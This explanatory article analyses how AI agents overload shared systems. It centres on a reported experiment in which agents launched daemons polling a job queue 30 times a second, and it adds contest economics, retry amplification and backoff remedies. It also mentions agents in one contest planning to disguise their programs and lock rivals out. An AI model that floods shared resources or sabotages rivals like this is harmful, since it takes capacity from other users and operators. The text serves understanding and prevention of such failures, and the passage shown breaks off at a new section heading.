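# How AI agents overload shared systems: polling, request flooding and contention for bandwidth and compute

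## The job-queue experiment and the terms needed to read it

Computers that many people share, such as a university's cluster or the servers behind a website, can do only so much work at a time. When users ask for more, some have to wait or go without, and engineers have long had rules for deciding who. AI agents are newer users of these systems. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer system over many steps. For example, it might read a file, run a command, look at the result and pick the next command. The word "agent" has no agreed definition, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its research on how people use agents. The loop and the tools matter for overload because they let a model send requests to other machines for hours with nobody at the keyboard. If several agents need the same bandwidth, computing time or job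 slots, each may gain by asking more often or for more, and together they can overload the system.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's most capable models, published the clearest demonstration so far in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* on 13 August 2026. The team asked agents to manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth, meaning it could carry only a certain amount of traffic in a given time. The agents had no other means to coordinate. To get their jobs through, they quickly set up small background programs that requested service from the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

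A request is one message asking a system for service, whether or not the system grants it. The 2.4 million requests are therefore messages, and most were presumably repeated attempts to submit the same jobs. A program polls when it repeatedly asks whether something is ready or free. A daemon is a program that runs unattended in the background, and a polling daemon does nothing but poll.

The daemon makes the large number of requests possible. Without one, the agent would have to call the model before each request, which takes time and uses tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a study of how to schedule many coding agents at once, a single agent session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls to the model. A daemon running at 30 requests a second sends dozens of requests in its first few seconds. The agent uses tokens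 to write the daemon, but the daemon's requests use none.

### The arithmetic of one run

Dividing 2.4 million requests by 117 accepted jobs gives about 20,500 requests per accepted job. A daemon that polls 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour, so the 2.4 million requests amount to about 22 daemon-hours, a daemon-hour being one daemon running for one hour. That is less running time than the total suggests, since 22 daemons could send all the requests in about an hour, or one daemon could send them in less than a day.

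The same calculation shows that we can infer little about the queue's speed from the total. Each row below describes a run that would fit Anthropic's figures if every daemon kept to 30 requests a second and every poll counted as one job request.

| Daemons running | Time to send 2.4 million requests | Accepted jobs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 hours 13 minutes | 5 |
| 5 | 4 hours 27 minutes | 26 |
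| 20 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 105 |
| 100 | 13 minutes | 527 |

The rate of accepted jobs differs a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell which row is right. It gives such details for other experiments in the same post: 45 agents in a search for software vulnerabilities, 12 hours for each attempt at building a game, and 120 episodes per model in a contest over one codebase. For the job queue, it gives neither the number of agents nor the length of the run. It does not name the model either, though a remark that agents elsewhere presumably "won't all be Claudes" implies that these were. It also omits the instructions to the agents, the number of different jobs they had to place, and the capacity of the queue. The number of runs is unpublished too, so "in one run" could refer to a typical run or the worst of many.

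*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary that appeared three days after the post, points out that Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code. The commentary also says the agents "each" launched daemons, but Anthropic wrote only that the agents flooded the system with them. Two or three busy agents could account for the total of 22 daemon-hours.

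### Whether the flood cost any work

Capacity is the most work that a shared resource can do in a given time, and overload is the state in which demand exceeds capacity. A job queue can be overloaded in two ways, because it can answer only so many messages a second and the machines behind it can run only so many jobs. Polling daemons use the capacity to answer messages. If answering a poll takes bandwidth or processor time that the jobs need, polling also reduces the capacity to run jobs, and more polling means fewer jobs get done. If refusing a request takes almost no resources, the jobs run at the usual pace despite the polling. Anthropic does not say which kind of system it built.

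So the measure that matters is useful throughput, the rate at which a system completes wanted work, excluding anything it refused, repeated or abandoned. The 2.4 million requests and the acceptance rate of about one in 20,500 show that nearly all the requests were wasted, but not whether any jobs were lost. If the system could have handled 120 jobs during the run, the 117 it did handle were 97.5 percent of the possible total, and the flood did almost no harm to the work. If it could have handled 2,000, the agents lost 94 percent of the jobs they might have had.

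Accepted jobs are not quite the right thing to count, either, since a system can accept a job and never finish it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AOS-Bench*, a test of how well one agent system handles a stream of tasks on a single machine, found a good example of the difference. Their agents could "claim" a task, which only marked it as taken. On workloads of twenty tasks, extra guidance on how to manage the work raised the share of tasks that agents claimed and lowered the share they delivered. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on every finished task and divided the total reward for verified work by the elapsed time:

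useful throughput = verified work completed ÷ time taken

The division matters because a faster system can complete less of the work. In the paper's example, an agent system that earns 60 percent of the reward in 40 minutes has nearly twice the throughput of one that earns 80 percent in 100 minutes (0.75 times the reward at 2.5 times the speed, or about 1.9). Scoring a job queue this way would require the number of finished jobs and the time taken, and Anthropic has published neither.

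Tasks can also wait a long time on a machine that isn't full. In the same tests, median processor use stayed below 30 percent of the available cores while tasks waited, under every policy that Zhu and colleagues tried. One agent system managed these tasks and nothing else competed for the machine, so the waste didn't come from a flood of requests. Still, the result means that Anthropic's system may have been idle between polls, and the 2.4 million refusals alone don't establish that it was working at its limit.

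Running the same jobs on the same system for the same length of time, with one agent or a first-come list deciding the order, would settle the matter. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made a comparison of this kind for a related problem in *Worse Together*. Between 4 and 16 simulated researchers each wanted a list of jobs run overnight, and they shared a token budget too small for all the jobs. In the first arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served every researcher. In the second, each researcher had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In the third, the agents were separate and could not message one another. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the value of the best possible plan.

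With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 percent of the optimum, the agents that could talk reached 30 percent, and the silent agents reached 7 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent. The silent teams are the most similar to the agents in the job-queue experiment, and here the loss of useful work is clear because their scores can be compared with a coordinator's.

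It would be a mistake to apply those numbers to Anthropic's queue, though, because Paliskara and colleagues saw no flood. In the teams that could talk, much of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 percent to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. A shared resource can yield little because its users ask too much of it or because they hardly ask at all, and a count of completed jobs alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

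The size of the loss also varies a good deal. In their second environment, four agents each had to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline, with only one or two machines to run the tests. This setup is closer to a job queue than the token budget is. The separate agents, which could leave comments for one another, still achieved 81 percent (Opus 5) and 78 percent (Sonnet 5) of the value of the best plan, against 92 and 93 percent for the coordinator. Disorder therefore reduced the result by 11 to 15 points, whereas in the token budget it reduced Opus 5's result to less than half of the coordinator's. An estimate of the jobs lost to the 2.4 million requests could fall anywhere in that range, or possibly outside it.

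### Why an agent would poll

The rate of 30 requests a second may have been a result of how the queue worked, and the published evidence does not support attributing it to greed. If the queue had no waiting list, where an agent could leave its job and keep its place, and sent no notification when a slot came free, an agent could find a free slot only by asking repeatedly. Anthropic does not say whether the queue had either feature.

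People who build tools for agents treat polling as what agents do when they have no better way to wait. CrewAI's *Wait Tool*, a documentation page for its agent-building framework, explains that an agent with no way to let time pass "either polls in a tight loop or gives up" before a long job is done. The tool lets the agent pause for a set number of seconds before it checks again. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a feature called Monitor to its coding agent Claude Code. Monitor starts a background watcher and passes each event to the model as it happens, so the agent can react to a finished build or a crashed server without running its own polling loop. Both tools are for an agent waiting for its own work, with no other agent competing with it, and the vendors still thought polling was common enough to build a remedy.

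That explains why the agents polled better than it explains why they polled so often. An agent that only wanted to know when a slot was free could have asked once a minute. Asking thirty times a second makes sense if other agents are asking too and each open slot goes to whoever asks first. Anthropic's phrase about agents getting "their jobs through" suggests this, but an agent can want its job to run without wanting to keep others out. For the contest over a codebase, Anthropic published excerpts from the agents' reasoning in which they planned to disguise their programs and lock each other out, but it published nothing similar for the queue. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the agents flooded the queue without malice and that they had all arrived at the same move, which made sense for each one individually. The first conclusion is a fair inference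 from what Anthropic published. The second agrees with Anthropic, which lists the flood among the failures that come from agents behaving alike, but confirming it would require the individual agents' logs.

### Four ways to overload a queue

"Flooding" covers several failures with different causes and remedies. In one, agents race to request a free slot first. When the slot goes to the next request that arrives, an agent that polls twice as often as its neighbor has a better chance of getting it, so the neighbor has a reason to poll more often too. The number of requests rises while the number of jobs stays the same.

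Retries can make an overload worse even without a race. A retry is a request that a program sends again after the system refused the first one or failed to answer in time. If a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 120, it refuses 20. If those 20 are sent again a second later along with 120 new ones, the server receives 140, so the overload grows even though the rate of new requests hasn't changed.

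Agents can also overload a system by sending requests at the same moment. Thirty agents that each send one request a minute produce an average of one request every two seconds, which almost any system can handle. If all thirty send their requests at the start of each minute, the system gets thirty at once, which may be too many, and then none for the other 59 seconds.

Agents ask for too much when the total size of their requests exceeds what the system has. Ten agents that each reserve a fifth of a machine have requested two machines in only ten messages. A cap on the number of requests would not prevent this, just as a cap on job size would not have stopped the polling daemons.

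Anthropic's run looks like a race to submit requests, and it very probably involved retrying too, since a daemon sends another request a thirtieth of a second after one is refused. Anthropic has not said whether the agents also started their daemons at the same time or requested more of the system than their jobs needed.

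## Why faster polling pays each agent and starves the system

An agent that has a queue to itself gains a little by polling faster. If it polls r times a second, its polls are 1/r seconds apart, and a slot that opens at a random moment goes unnoticed for half that gap on average:

average delay = 1 ÷ (2r) seconds

An agent that polls 30 times a second has a delay of a sixtieth of a second, and one that polls every ten seconds has a delay of five seconds. The faster agent therefore puts 300 times the load on the queue to save about five seconds, or 0.14 percent of a one-hour job's running time. Polling once a second instead of every ten seconds saves 4.5 of those seconds for ten times the load. Increasing the rate to 30 polls a second multiplies the load by another 30 and saves less than half a second more.

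Engineers faced the same trade-off inside single computers. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1996) compared polling with interrupts, the signals a device sends to the processor when something happens. Computers of the time could respond to an interrupt in a few tens of microseconds. To react as fast by polling, they would have had to poll tens of thousands of times a second.

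A lone agent that weighed its costs would settle on a moderate polling rate. Suppose each request costs it c, each second of delay costs it w, and it expects to wait T seconds for a slot. If it polls r times per second, polling costs crT and delay costs w/(2r) on average. The sum is smallest when r = √(w/(2cT)), so reducing c by a factor of 100 raises the best rate only tenfold.

### The race for a free slot

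When an agent has rivals, it can lose the slot by polling too late. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) gives the example of a bookshop that will receive a first edition at an unknown time. Alice waits for the shop's website, which updates every ten minutes. Bob repeatedly queries the live inventory, which loads the shop's system, and buys the book if one of his checks finds it first. Bob could check once a minute and usually win if Alice were his only rival, but if another customer also checks the live inventory, he has to check more often than that customer does.

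If a queue gives each free slot to the first agent that asks, an agent that polls r times a second wins with probability r/R, where R is the group's total polls per second. Ten agents polling once a second each win a tenth of the slots. If one of them moves to 30 polls a second, it wins 30 out of 39, or 77 percent. The ratio is exact when requests arrive at random moments. When agents poll at fixed intervals, the advantage of polling faster is slightly larger. An agent polling twice as often as its only rival wins three slots in four, instead of two in three.

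Economists call this a Tullock contest. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) credits the model to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, in which firms spend money to win a privilege, such as a monopoly license, and the spending produces nothing. Here the privilege is a job slot, and agents compete for it by sending requests instead of spending money.

Let a slot be worth V to the agent that wins it, and let each request cost its sender c. It is easiest to count requests per slot, with x for one agent's requests and X for everyone's. The agent's expected gain is

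V × x/X − c × x

One more request raises its chance of winning by about (X − x)/X². The agent does better by adding requests as long as V times that increase is more than c, and it stops where the two are equal. If n identical agents all do this, X equals nx, and solving for x gives

requests per agent = V(n − 1) ÷ (n²c)

requests in total = V(n − 1) ÷ (nc)

At this point, the equilibrium of the contest, no agent can gain by changing its own number of requests while the others keep theirs. With ten agents and a slot worth 1, each agent sends 9 requests per slot if a request costs 0.01, for a total of 90. If a request costs 0.0001, each sends 900, for a total of 9,000. When the cost falls by a factor of 100, agents in the contest send 100 times as many requests, while a lone agent would send only ten times as many.

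Extra requests don't create more slots. When each request costs 0.01, each of the ten agents wins a tenth of the time, spends 0.09 on nine requests and keeps 0.01. If all ten sent one request per slot, each would still win a tenth of the time but keep 0.09, nine times as much. But if the other nine each sent one request, an agent would do best by sending 21, which would win it the slot 70 percent of the time and leave it 0.49 after costs.

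The total number of requests depends much more on the cost of each request than on the number of agents. At the same cost per request, two agents send a total of 50 requests per slot, ten send 90 and a hundred send 99. As n grows, total spending on requests approaches V, the value of the slot. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* attributes a related claim to Richard Posner, who argued in 1975 that if anyone may enter such a contest, newcomers will keep joining until the total spent equals the prize.

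Agents whose jobs differ in value poll at different rates. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for that case, which includes a threshold value below which a contestant does nothing. If ten agents each have a job worth 1, an eleventh whose job is worth less than 0.9 sends no requests. Competition for slots therefore favors more valuable jobs, but imperfectly. With two agents whose jobs are worth 1 and 0.5, the less valuable job still gets a third of the slots. The sorting also depends on each agent's own estimate of its job's value, and nothing makes those estimates comparable.

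### Why a daemon makes requests almost free

A daemon's requests use no tokens, so the agent spends tokens only once, to write the program. This one-time spending affects whether an agent enters the contest but not how many requests it sends afterward. c then consists only of a little processor time and network traffic on the agent's own machine.

The server's cost of answering isn't part of c, because the operator and the other users bear it. Suppose each request costs the operator 0.001 on the scale where a slot is worth 1. At 90 requests per slot, the operator's total cost is 0.09. At 9,000 requests, it is 9, or nine times the slot's value. Anthropic's run had roughly 20,500 requests per accepted job, which would fit ten agents whose cost per request is about 1/23,000 of a job's value, though other combinations would also fit.

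Trading bots on low-fee blockchains are conventional programs, not AI agents, but they have the same incentive, with real money at stake. A blockchain is a shared ledger on which many computers carry out transactions for a fee. When prices differ between two exchanges on it, the first transaction to reach the gap takes the profit. Some bots find a gap and then send one transaction to trade on it. Others send a stream of transactions that each look for a gap while running and trade only if one exists, which amounts to polling.

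Wu and Öz counted the trades and failed attempts of both kinds of bot on Base, a low-fee network built on the Ethereum blockchain, from June 2025 to February 2026. The polling bots completed 4.87 million trades and made 934 million failed attempts, or about 192 failures per trade. The bots that found the gap beforehand had about three failures per trade. The polling bots made 23 percent of all the trades but 95 percent of the failed attempts.

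A model built for these bots arrives at nearly the same formula as the contest. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, suppose that a gap worth V appears at a random place in a sequence of S polling transactions. It can fall in any of S + 1 positions, and in all but the last some transaction follows and takes it. Each transaction therefore earns V/(S + 1) on average. New ones keep coming until that equals the cost c, so

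S = V/c − 1

With V at 1 and the cost c at 0.01, that is 99 transactions, compared with 90 requests in the ten-agent contest. If c falls to 0.0001, the totals rise to 9,999 transactions and 9,000 requests.

Data from Base fit the prediction that cheaper requests bring many more of them, but they don't isolate the cause. An upgrade in March 2024 sharply reduced costs on Base and similar networks. Wang and colleagues report that, by June 2025, the computation used by polling transactions on Base had grown 184-fold, while all other use had grown 11.4-fold. Base also raised its capacity in that period, which would attract more polling too, according to their model. *When Priority Fails* (2025), which examined failed transactions on five such networks, concludes that the fall in costs made the strategy viable. It also found that bots rarely paid for priority, even where they could, and sent duplicate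 transactions instead.

### What the polls cost the server

An illustration with invented numbers, which do not describe Anthropic's setup, shows how polls reduce useful throughput. Take a server that can do 1,000 units of work a second. Answering a request costs 1 unit, even if the answer is a refusal, and running a job costs 100. With no polls to answer, the server could run 10 jobs a second. With them,

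jobs per second = (1,000 − polls per second) ÷ 100

Twenty agents polling once a second use 20 units and leave room for 9.8 jobs. At 30 polls a second each, they use 600 units and leave room for 4. With 34 agents polling at that rate, the polls would need 1,020 units, more than the server has, so it uses all its capacity to refuse requests and runs no jobs.

Real servers can get into this state. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, notes that refusing requests also uses resources, and that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processor time on refusals. Refusing a request that needs only something held in memory uses almost as many resources as answering it, since most of the work is receiving the message and sending a reply.

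Mogul and Ramakrishnan measured such a decline. They sent packets, the small units in which networks carry data, to a computer that ran them through a filtering program and forwarded them. Above about 2,000 packets a second, the computer forwarded fewer packets as more arrived, and at about 6,000 it forwarded none. It gave incoming packets priority over everything else, so it kept accepting new ones, had no time left to forward them, and discarded them half processed.

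Adding capacity helps less than it would without the race. If the agents send 90 requests for every slot, as in the contest at a cost of 0.01, each completed job uses 190 units of the server's capacity, and the server completes 5.3 jobs a second. Doubling the server's capacity doubles the jobs it completes, but 47 percent of the new capacity goes to answering polls. Wang and colleagues report that on Base, polling transactions absorbed about half of the capacity that the network added through early 2025. The two figures are close by coincidence, but the mechanism is the same, since more slots give the agents more to race for.

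At 9,000 requests per slot, the server would complete one job about every nine seconds, assuming each agent ignores the jobs its own polls displace. Agents that took those jobs into account would stop adding polls sooner. Even if requests were free, the server would not come to a complete standstill, but the polls of n such agents would take up (n − 1)/n of it. With ten agents, that is 900 of the 1,000 units, which leaves room for one job a second instead of ten. Each agent stops there because another poll would displace more of its own jobs than it would win from the others.

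### The commons and the prisoner's dilemma

The same illustration shows why restraint is hard to keep up. Suppose all twenty agents always have jobs waiting and win slots in proportion to how often they poll. The table shows one agent's choice between 1 and 30 polls a second.

| Its polls per second | Polls per second by each of the other 19 | Jobs per second it gets | Jobs per second for all 20 |
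|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 1 | 5.82 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.0075 | 4.3 |

An agent gets more jobs by polling 30 times a second, whatever the others do. But when all twenty do so, each gets less than half the jobs it got when they all polled once a second. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a choice that benefits each player but harms them all when everyone makes it. In the table, the first agent to speed up reduces total throughput by only 3 percent, so an operator who watched only finished jobs would hardly notice. Yet each of the other nineteen loses 60 percent of its jobs, which gives it a reason to speed up too. An agent that still polls once a second after the rest have sped up gets a job about every two minutes instead of every two seconds.

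With many users and one resource, this is also a tragedy of the commons. The name comes from a shared pasture that herders overgraze because each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a team of agents that share a fixed daily pool of credits for a software service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to the job queue, in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share a service that limits requests. If too many of them use it aggressively, the service slows down for everyone, and the assistants are anonymous and have no way to agree on limits.

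The damage from overuse is easier to undo in a queue than in a pasture, because overusing a server doesn't reduce its later capacity. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), for example, four agents share an energy reserve that, like a pasture, refills under moderate use but degrades when they draw more than it can renew. The server in the illustration, by contrast, has its full 1,000 units again every second. If the daemons stopped, it would immediately return to 10 jobs a second, unless the refused requests had piled up and came back as retries.

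Neither comparison implies that the resource must fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points to classical research on commons that lasted, which had monitoring, enforceable quotas, and penalties that rose with repeated offenses. A queue's operator can monitor use more easily than most herders can, because every request passes through the server, where the operator can count it. The agents may see only their own refusals. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can deter selfishness by retaliating, but an agent can't do that unless it can tell who has been polling too fast. Communication doesn't always prevent selfishness either. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

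### Where the model may fail

The contest model assumes that sending more requests gives an agent a better chance, but many queues don't work that way. If the server keeps a waiting list, a second request from the same agent gains nothing, and if it draws at random among the waiting agents, thirty requests count the same as one. The race can also be harsher than the model assumes. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the contestant with the highest effort always wins. This is an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. An agent polling slightly slower than its fastest rival would then get nothing, so no steady rate is safe, and agents would do best to vary their rates unpredictably.

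The damage depends on how much of the server's capacity each refusal uses. If answering a poll took a hundredth of a unit in the illustration, 34 agents polling 30 times a second would use about 10 units, and the server could still run 9.9 jobs a second. The agents would poll just as fast, since each poll would take the same resources on their side, but almost no work would be lost. Operators can design servers to use less capacity on refusals. AWS's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* advises that a server nearing overload should reject excess requests so that it can work on the ones it accepts. When Mogul and Ramakrishnan changed their machine's software to drop excess packets before doing any work on them, it kept forwarding at input rates that had previously stopped it.

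For AI agents, the weakest assumption is that they calculate. Trading bots can move toward the equilibrium without each solving an equation, because people tune them for profit and switch off those that lose money. An agent that writes a daemon to get one afternoon's jobs through has not gone through that process. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares how language models and people play strategic games, searched for published studies of the two in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does include an all-pay auction among its games. Models from different companies behaved more alike when competing than when cooperating. That gives some support to the idea that agents would join a race, but bidding once in an auction is very different from choosing how often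 a program should poll.

Other evidence suggests cruder reasoning. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly decided whether to ask for a share of a limited resource, and their choices were consistent with simple rules of thumb, such as expecting the resource to be free because it had been free in the last two rounds. Agents might likewise choose 30 polls a second because it looked like a sensible loop setting, without considering their rivals. The flood would be the same size, but the remedies would differ, because an agent that doesn't weigh costs may not poll less when requests become more expensive.

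An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying the number of agents and the cost of a request. In the contest, an agent with no rivals has no race to win and would save only a few seconds by polling faster, so it should poll far more slowly than an agent in a group. If a lone agent still set its daemon to 30 polls a second, competition would not explain the rate.

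## Retries that prolong an overload, and how backing off ends it

Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original surge has passed, because each refusal triggers another request and each extra request makes further refusals more likely. An overload caused by polling daemons, by contrast, ends once the daemons stop.

### How refusals multiply requests

Suppose each request fails with probability p, and a program gives up on a task after k attempts. It always sends a first request, sends a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The average is

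requests per task = (1 − p^k) ÷ (1 − p)

A program that tries each task up to five times sends an average of 1.1 requests per task when one request in ten fails and 4.1 when nine in ten fail. Retries therefore add little load to a healthy server but roughly quadruple the load on one that is already failing most requests. With no limit on attempts, the average is 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the fraction of requests that fail, and it grows without bound as p approaches 1. Anthropic does not say whether the daemons in its job-queue run had a limit on attempts or any rule for slowing down.

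The formula treats p as fixed, but in practice it changes, as Mehan and Saluja (2026) note in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*. A pause may give a fault time to clear, but an overloaded service fails more often with each wave of retries.

Programs that retry failed requests are often nested inside other programs that also retry. If three nested layers each make up to four attempts, one task can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the server at the bottom. Mild faults usually cause far fewer requests, because an outer layer retries only after the layer inside it has used all its attempts. The table shows the average number of requests per task when only the bottom server fails.

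| Share of requests that fail | One layer, four attempts | Three nested layers, four attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

Nesting retries barely changes the load when half the requests fail, but multiplies it by twelve when 99 percent fail. An engineer who tests nested retries only against occasional faults would therefore miss the problem.

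### Where agents add layers

A harness is the program that sends requests to a language model and runs its tools. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) lists three parts of a harness that detect a failed request: the code that sends it, the loop that runs the agent, and the code that handles a stalled reply. If each part retries independently, the numbers of attempts multiply. Joshi's harness tries three times in each of six rounds, so it can send 18 requests for a single model reply. A limit on rounds and a deadline cap the total, and in one test against an overloaded provider, the harness stopped retrying after about 260 seconds.

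Other software can add its own retry loops. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, tested two libraries that Java programs use to call language models. By default, Spring AI tries a call up to four times and LangChain4j up to three. A developer who wraps one of these calls in a general-purpose retry tool adds a second loop around the first.

Those requests all go to the company that runs the model. Requests to a job queue go through the agent's tools, which can have several layers of retries too. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) report in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. Beneath the plugin, the tool's own client library may retry, and above it the model reads the error and decides whether to call the tool again. An agent that delegates work to a sub-agent adds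 one more layer if it responds to the sub-agent's failure by starting another sub-agent.

The model is an unpredictable layer. Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, that called for a retry. Five of them retried in at most 37 percent of cases. But models also repeated calls that could not succeed. In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access outright. One request was enough to learn this, but Qwen3-8B made 7.7 on average and the larger Qwen3-32B made 3.8. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) describes an agent in which both layers retried. Its harness retried rate-limit errors up to eight times, and the model sometimes kept calling a failing tool until the conversation grew too long to continue.

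Setting a retry limit at each layer only loosely bounds the total, because the limits multiply. tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, recommends at most two or three retries per operation across the whole stack, so if the client library makes three, the layers above it should make none. This requires the layers to coordinate their retries. Mehan and Saluja looked for such coordination in 23 open-source Python projects with retry code and found none. The projects were ordinary microservices, not agents, but agents call services like these.

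### Overload that outlives its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes systems that fail to recover after a shock. A system in a stable state returns to normal after any brief overload. A system in a vulnerable state runs well until a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads it. The overload then sets off a sustaining effect, such as retries, that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. This is called a metastable failure. Haeberlen (2025) explains in *Modeling Metastability* that throughput recovers after the shock in an ordinary overload, but not in a metastable failure.

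An example with invented numbers shows how retries can keep a server overloaded. Users send 700 new tasks a second, and each task gets up to three attempts, one second apart. The server can handle 1,000 requests a second, so it normally has spare capacity. When more than 1,000 arrive in a second, its queue becomes so long that many senders time out before their turn comes. The server still works on their requests, but nobody is waiting for the answers, and only 400 requests a second succeed. Then new tasks double to 1,400 for one second.

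| Second | New tasks | Retries | Total requests | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0 | 700 | 0% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | 71% |
| 2 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 76% |
| 3 | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 700 | 988 | 1,688 | 76% |
| 5 | 700 | 961 | 1,661 | 76% |
| Later | 700 | 926 | about 1,630 | 75% |

The burst lasts one second, but the overload continues indefinitely. At about 1,630 requests a second, three in four requests fail. Each second, 400 tasks succeed and 300 run out of attempts, although the same server was completing all 700 before the burst. The retry formula gives this steady failure rate. If p is the fraction of requests that fail, tasks complete at a rate of 700 × (1 − p³) a second, which must equal 400, so p is about 0.75.

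The overload continues even though demand has already returned to normal. The server could clear its queue only if new tasks fell below about 510 a second, which would bring the total under 1,000. Engineers can estimate such thresholds for real services with queueing models and simulators, as *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

Retries alone would not have kept this server overloaded. If it had still completed 1,000 requests a second during the burst, it would have refused 400 in the first second and 100 in the next, and been back within capacity in the third. A server that completes tasks faster than new ones arrive must eventually catch up, however often refused tasks are retried. The overload lasts only if the server also wastes work, as it does here on requests whose senders have given up, or as it might in a flooded job queue by spending its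 time on refusals.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) added this distinction to the theory in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A sustaining effect can add load, as retries do, or reduce capacity, as when a server spends more and more of its time clearing its own memory. They also searched hundreds of public incident reports and collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including one case from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of them. Most outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, and in over 55 percent of cases engineers recovered by reducing the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. Many of the reports gave little detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge what had sustained the failure. The count shows that the pattern recurs, but not how common it is among all outages.

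Huang and colleagues also explain why operators accept the risk. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, handles nine in ten of them. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Limiting the system to 300 requests a second would be safe but would waste most of the cache's capacity.

Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering and operations research had long known about such failures. Computer networks had also failed this way. In October 1986, the internet had the first of a series of congestion collapses, which Van Jacobson described two years later in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. Throughput between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Senders whose timers ran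 out too early sent packets again while the originals were still waiting in queues, so the links filled with copies. As in the example, extra sending wasted capacity, which led to more extra sending.

### Waiting longer, and at random

The simplest remedy is for a sender to wait longer after each failure. In exponential backoff, the sender doubles the wait each time. Mehan and Saluja trace the method to Metcalfe and Boggs, who used it on Ethernet, the local network standard, when machines had tried to transmit at the same moment.

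An agent that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it after each refusal retries 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds after the first refusal. It sends five retries in the first minute, while an agent retrying every second sends 60. In an hour it sends eleven, compared with 108,000 from a daemon polling 30 times a second. By then it is waiting more than half an hour between attempts, and a slot could open and close without the agent noticing. Practical rules therefore cap the wait. With a 30-second cap, the agent sends about 120 requests an hour and notices a free slot 15 seconds late on average, a delay equal to 0.4 percent of a one-hour job's running time.

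Doubling the waits doesn't separate senders that failed together. If 600 agents receive a refusal at the same instant and all wait eight seconds, the server faces 600 requests at the same instant again. Jitter, a random change to each wait, breaks up the crowd. Klymenko's version of the rule combines the two:

wait = min(c, b × 2^(k−1)) × (1 − j + jU)

Here b is the first wait, c the cap, k the number of failures so far, j the share of the wait to randomize, and U a fresh random number between 0 and 1. With j at 0.5, an eight-second wait becomes anything from four to eight seconds, so the 600 requests arrive at about 150 a second. If the server can accept 100 a second, it refuses about 200 requests over those four seconds, and their senders next wait between 8 and 16 seconds. These waits spread the 200 retries over roughly twelve seconds, or about 17 a second, which the server can easily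 handle. Jitter is especially useful for agents built on the same model, since they may well start at the same time.

Agent software includes such rules. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, defaults to three retries with jitter and waits of at most 30 seconds. Ordinary services often lack them. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry configurations in their 23 projects, of which about 31 percent retried without any delay and only one used jitter. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* opens with an employee asking why people always forget to add jitter.

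Backoff is better at preventing a metastable failure than at ending one. In the example, 1,000 tasks fail during the burst. If their retries came back evenly over ten seconds instead of all in the next second, they would add 100 requests a second to the usual 700, and the metastable failure would never start. But once the load has settled at 1,630 requests a second, longer waits don't reduce it, because new tasks keep arriving and retries postponed earlier arrive in place of those being postponed now.

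The result is different for a fixed group of senders. An agent polling to place one job adds no new work until that job is placed, so each longer wait reduces the total request rate. Agents in a job queue may be closer to this case than to the steady stream, provided each has a limited list of jobs.

### Budgets and circuit breakers

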